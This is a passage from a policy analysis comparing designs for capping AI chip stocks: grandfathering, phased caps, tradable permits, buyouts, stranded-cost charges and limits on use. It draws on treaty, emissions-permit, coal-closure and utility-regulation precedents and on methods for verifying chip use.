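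Even the number of existing chips is in dispute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but it could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records can also differ widely. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

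A freeze based on declared chips would give China a reason to reveal smuggled ones, because each one declared would raise its allowance. American negotiators would then have to either accept chips that reached China in violation of US law, or exclude them and give China a reason to keep them hidden. Counting only chips that inspectors have seen would at least prevent either country from claiming an allowance for data centers it might never build.

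## Which cap designs would strand less?

Freezing the AI chip stock at today's level could strand about $1 trillion of investment, nearly all of it in unfinished data-center halls and contracts. A government could reduce that loss by letting more chips into service, or by limiting what chips do instead of how many there are. Other designs leave the total loss much the same but change who bears it.

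### Exempting existing chips and allowing replacement

The simplest design combines grandfathering with a replacement rule. Owners register their existing chips and keep running them, but they can add new chips only when they retire the same amount of computing power. This protects owners of running chips and their lenders, and it costs the government nothing. Companies with chips on order get little help, since they can't install them until old chips are retired.

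The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had a similar rule for warships. Scher and colleagues describe how the naval powers declared their largest ships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. A ship generally had to be 20 years old before a navy could replace it. The treaty also let navies salvage some unfinished ships, and the United States turned two half-built battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

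An owner could cheat by reporting a working chip as broken, installing the replacement and running both. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prevent this by counting broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days.

Even a replacement rule that counts computing power (in H100-equivalents) instead of chips would let inference capacity grow. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's data from memory for each one. The speed of this reading, called memory bandwidth, usually limits how fast the chip can generate tokens. Total bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for computing power, so a replacement rule might need to limit both.

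An exemption can also set off a rush to buy chips before the rule takes effect. The government can avoid this by exempting only chips that were in service on a date before it announced the rule.

### Announcing a cap early and tightening it in steps

Under a phased cap, a government could allow projects under construction to open, ban all further chips, and lower the cap as chips wear out. The world's stock would then peak at about 85 million H100-equivalents, and owners would lose about $0.6 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

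A cap that falls in steps can follow the rate at which chips retire. If chips last five years and most are new, as they are today, the stock would shrink to 95% of its peak after two years, 85% after three and 61% after four. A cap that fell at this pace would never force owners to switch off a working chip and would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents after four years. A cap that fell by 15 percentage points a year would force them to switch off a quarter of the original chips by the end of the second year.

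The main drawback is the delay. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, after four years it will be 1/81 of what it was. The smaller stock of chips could then support far more capable AI than the larger stock did at its peak.

Long notice periods also work badly for AI chips, because the stock can grow so much before the cap takes effect. In 1990 Congress passed limits on power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions that took effect in 1995, giving owners five years to adapt. If the chip stock grew 2.5-fold a year over the same notice period, it would be almost 100 times as large by the time the cap applied. A phased cap therefore has to restrict new orders almost immediately, even if the later steps come slowly.

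AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much looser version called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay building AI far more capable than humans until 2040. Production of computing power could still grow fourfold a year, according to a review titled *Plan A by AI 2040*, and the American cap in 2032 would be 5 billion H100-equivalents. That is roughly what the country would have if its stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Such a cap would strand almost no investment, but it would restrain companies only if AI and robots made chip production grow faster than it does now.

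Later governments could also abandon the schedule, and companies that expect this will keep investing.

### Tradable permits

Under a permit system, every running chip needs a permit, and the number of permits equals the cap. Owners can buy and sell permits, so a company with new, uninstalled chips can pay another company to retire old ones. How the government hands out the permits determines who gains and who loses, but doesn't change how well the cap restrains AI.

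Suppose two companies own all the AI chips in a country, and each chip cost $40,000. Company A runs 100,000 chips and has another 20,000 in crates. Company B runs 20,000 and has another 80,000 in crates. A new cap allows 120,000 chips to run for the next five years.

Scarcity adds $4,000 a year to the rent on each running chip, or $20,000 over five years, so a chip with a permit is worth $60,000. But there are 100,000 more chips than permits, and a chip without one sells for only $15,000, so a permit is worth the difference, $45,000. The companies lose $25,000 on every chip they own, and free permits can make up for that loss.

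| How the government hands out permits | Company A | Company B | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Loses $3.0bn | Loses $2.5bn | Gains $5.4bn |
| Free, for chips already running | Gains $1.5bn | Loses $1.6bn | No gain |
| Free, for chips running or in crates | About even | About even | No gain |

Free permits for running chips would let Company A gain instead of lose. Extending the free permits to crated chips lets both companies roughly break even, which would probably reduce opposition the most. Customers pay the extra $2.4 billion in rent in all three cases.

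Europe's carbon market produced similar windfalls. Power companies raised electricity prices to reflect what their free permits were worth. Since 2013 most of them have had to buy permits at auction.

An auction would raise money that a government could pay out to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that income inequality would fall under a similar policy, which taxes capital such as computing hardware and robots to fund equal payments to everyone. Plan A envisions a citizen's dividend of $45,000 in 2032, but assumes that US output will be growing by about 80% a year by 2033. A government could instead use some of the revenue to compensate companies like Company B.

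Large companies might buy permits to keep competitors out, which is a serious risk because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Limiting how many permits one company may hold would help. Permits can also make the cap harder to lower, because owners will defend the value of their permits. When Congress created sulfur permits, it wrote into the law that they were not property rights. Chip permits could have the same clause and expire after a few years.

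*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes yearly permits for the computing operations that companies use for inference, but not for training, because it argues that a cap on all computing would be too harsh on research. The permits are meant to make AI more efficient. They would reduce the income data centers earn from serving users without limiting the largest training runs, so the design suits neither investors nor people who fear advanced AI.

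### Buying out capacity

A government can also pay owners to shut down. Germany did this with hard-coal power plants through a series of auctions. Owners named the payment they would accept to close, and the government accepted the best offers up to a maximum price.

In the first auction, in 2020, the government wanted to close 4 gigawatts and accepted 11 bids totaling 4.8 gigawatts, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*. The average price was €66,259 per megawatt, far below the maximum of €165,000, and the total cost was €317 million. S&P Global (2020) reported that each winner received the price it had bid.

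One winner was Moorburg, a 1.6-gigawatt plant in Hamburg that had cost about €3 billion and opened only in 2015. Even at the highest price the government accepted, €150,000 per megawatt, its owner would have received €240 million, or 8% of the construction cost. The rest was a sunk cost, and the plant's prospects were so poor that its owner was willing to close it for no more than that.

According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021), Germany's energy regulator scored each bid by dividing its price by the plant's past yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt, and ranked the lowest scores first. A plant that asked for €80,000 and emitted 4,000 tonnes per megawatt scored 20, so it beat one that asked for €60,000 and emitted 2,000 tonnes, which scored 30. The regulator gave worse scores to plants that the grid probably needed.

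Competition weakened by the third auction, which attracted so few bids that even the most expensive won. The average price rose to €102,799, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). The fifth auction also had too few bids, but its average was only €45,000, Enerdata reported. By then the law had lowered the maximum price, and owners who waited too long risked having to close without payment. The seven auctions covered about 10.7 gigawatts and more than 40 plants in total, according to Clean Energy Wire.

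Buying out AI chips would cost far more because they are profitable. At recent rents, an H100 earns about $12,000 a year above its running costs. If that income falls by 18% a year, an owner who expects to use the chip for three more years would want about $30,000 for it. Halving the world's stock at that price would cost about $600 billion. Rents would also rise as the supply shrank, so the remaining owners would ask for more.

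A government would get more for its money by buying out orders. Based on the earlier estimates, canceling contracts would cost about $7,000 per H100-equivalent removed. Companies could bid the payment they would accept to cancel, and the government could rank the bids by price per H100-equivalent. The five largest owners might not compete hard, so the government would need to set a maximum price that falls over time, as in Germany. It would also need a cap on chip stocks, or companies could spend the money on new chips.

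### Spreading the loss over time

American regulators faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they opened electricity markets to competition. Utilities had built expensive plants, many of them nuclear, and expected captive customers to pay for them over decades. Estimates of how much of this investment would be stranded by competition varied widely, but many fell between $100 billion and $200 billion.

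In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued Order 888, which required utilities to carry competitors' power on their lines. A wholesale customer that left for a competitor could owe its old utility an exit payment:

Payment = (yearly revenue from the customer − yearly market value of the freed power) × years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer

If a town left a utility that had expected to serve it for six more years at $50 million a year, and the utility could resell the power for $35 million a year, the town owed the $15 million difference for each of the six years, or $90 million. The rule applied to contracts signed by July 11, 1994. Utilities had to write any exit payment into later contracts, so they could not rely on the rule to protect new investments.

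To cover the rest, states added charges to electricity bills, which customers had to pay even if they changed suppliers. Some states also let utilities sell bonds and repay them from these charges. California's three large utilities raised about $6 billion this way in 1997. In Pennsylvania, PECO won the right to recover $5.26 billion and sold $4 billion of bonds in 1999.

Bonds reduce the cost because investors accept a low return when the law guarantees repayment. In the earlier example of a $1 billion power connection, the data center's minimum payments ended after 12 years with $600 million still to recover. Under ordinary regulation with an 8% return, customers would pay $81 million in the next year and about $1.06 billion over the remaining 18 years. If the utility instead sold bonds at 5%, customers would pay $51 million a year, or $924 million in total.

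A similar charge could cover the AI industry's own losses. Repaying $1 trillion over ten years at 5% interest would take about $130 billion a year. If the world's 40 million H100-equivalents are busy 70% of the time, a charge of 53 cents for each hour a chip is in use would raise that much. Because a cap fixes the number of chips, owners could not easily pass the charge on to customers. They would pay it mostly out of their scarcity rent, which was 65 cents an hour in the 2026 shortage. Companies that gained from the cap would thus pay those that lost, but might then have no reason to support the cap.

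Compensating companies for stranded data centers doesn't reduce the amount of investment stranded. It is also harder to justify for AI companies than for utilities, whose regulators had approved their plants and required them to serve everyone. And regulators can misjudge the loss. When natural gas became expensive in the 2000s, some nuclear plants turned out to be very profitable after customers had already covered their stranded costs.

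### Limiting use instead of stock

A use limit bans very large training runs but lets owners keep and add chips. It strands little investment if inference can take up the computing power that training no longer uses.

The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research and training, as at OpenAI, then banning all their research and training would free at most about a quarter of the world's capacity. Banning only the largest training runs would free much less. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs that produce released models accounted for 10–23% of research computing costs at three companies. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If those shares are typical, a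 ban on final runs would free about 2–6% of the world's capacity.

Demand for inference seems strong enough to fill even a quarter of the world's chips if they were freed up. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity is growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, if all other chips were already busy, rising demand would fill the freed ones in about three months.

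That estimate is uncertain. The newest Nvidia chips alone could produce from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model, depending on the length of users' requests, while Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion. Some chips could therefore stand idle if most requests were short. Demand also grows partly because models improve, and a training ban would delay those improvements.

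In the investor's model of a two-year pause in *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), hyperscalers' shares fall by 26% if a quarter of AI's near-term value depends on new training runs, and by 39% if 80% does. Most of the decline is from lost growth, since their data centers keep operating.

The main difficulty with a use limit is verifying it, because inspectors would have to tell training from inference inside data centers, whereas they can count chips without knowing what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the chips' owner records every job they run and inspectors repeat some of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust. If the records account for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a secret training run.

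Scher and Thiergart also consider it promising to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could keep fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be fast enough to send users their answers but too slow for the constant exchange of data in a large training run. This method would require physical inspections and small changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would not need to see a company's code. Most of the other methods they examine need years of development.

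Even good inspections might not preserve inference income forever. Barnett points out that training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. If a company had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, governments would have to control inference too. Owners might also have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not confirm, as under the draft treaty.

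### What companies and regulators can do now

Companies could reduce the cost of a future cap, without committing anyone to one, by adding clauses to new contracts that state who pays if a law stops chips from running. Such a clause might let a chip buyer postpone delivery and receive newer chips, or let a tenant leave for a fixed fee. If a landlord saw a 20% chance that the clause would cost it $500 million, it would need about $100 million in extra rent, or $5 million a year over a 20-year lease.

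A clause like this moves the loss to the landlord, but it also puts a price on the risk before anyone builds. Governments could encourage such clauses by setting a cutoff date, as Order 888 did, and announcing that owners will receive no compensation for contracts signed after it. Companies would then have to arrange their own protection.

Shorter leases would also reduce the payments that a cap could strand, unless the tenant guarantees the building's value, as Meta did at Hyperion.

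More state regulators could require minimum payments to utilities like Ohio's, and make them last until the utility has recovered its costs.

Developers could also design buildings that can serve other purposes. Ordinary servers use far less power per rack than AI chips and usually need air cooling, so a hall built only for AI suits them badly. Suppose flexible cooling adds $100 million to the cost of a $2 billion building and raises its salvage value after a cap by $600 million. The extra spending pays off if the chance of a cap is above one in six. A site near a city is also easier to reuse than a remote one, though land and power there usually cost more.

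### How the designs compare

The dollar figures below are the rough worldwide estimates used above, before subtracting scarcity rent.

| Design | Value stranded | Public cost | Strength of restraint | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt existing chips and allow replacement | About $1.0tn | None | Limits total computing power at once, but still allows large training runs | Moderate: count chips and confirm retirements |
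| Finish current projects, then tighten | About $0.6tn | None | Weak at first, stronger after several years | Moderate: same checks, with a changing limit |
| Tradable permits | Similar to the cap they enforce | None if free; an auction raises money | Same as the cap they enforce | Moderate: track permits as well as chips |
| Buy out capacity | Chips still go idle, but owners are paid | About $600bn or more to halve the stock | Strong only together with a cap | Moderate: confirm closures and cancellations |
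| Spread the loss over time | Unchanged | None if chip owners pay; large if taxpayers do | None of its own | Easy for chips, but regulators must estimate losses |
| Limit use instead of stock | Little, if inference fills the freed chips | Cost of inspections | Strong on large training runs, weak on other uses | Hard: establish what chips are doing |
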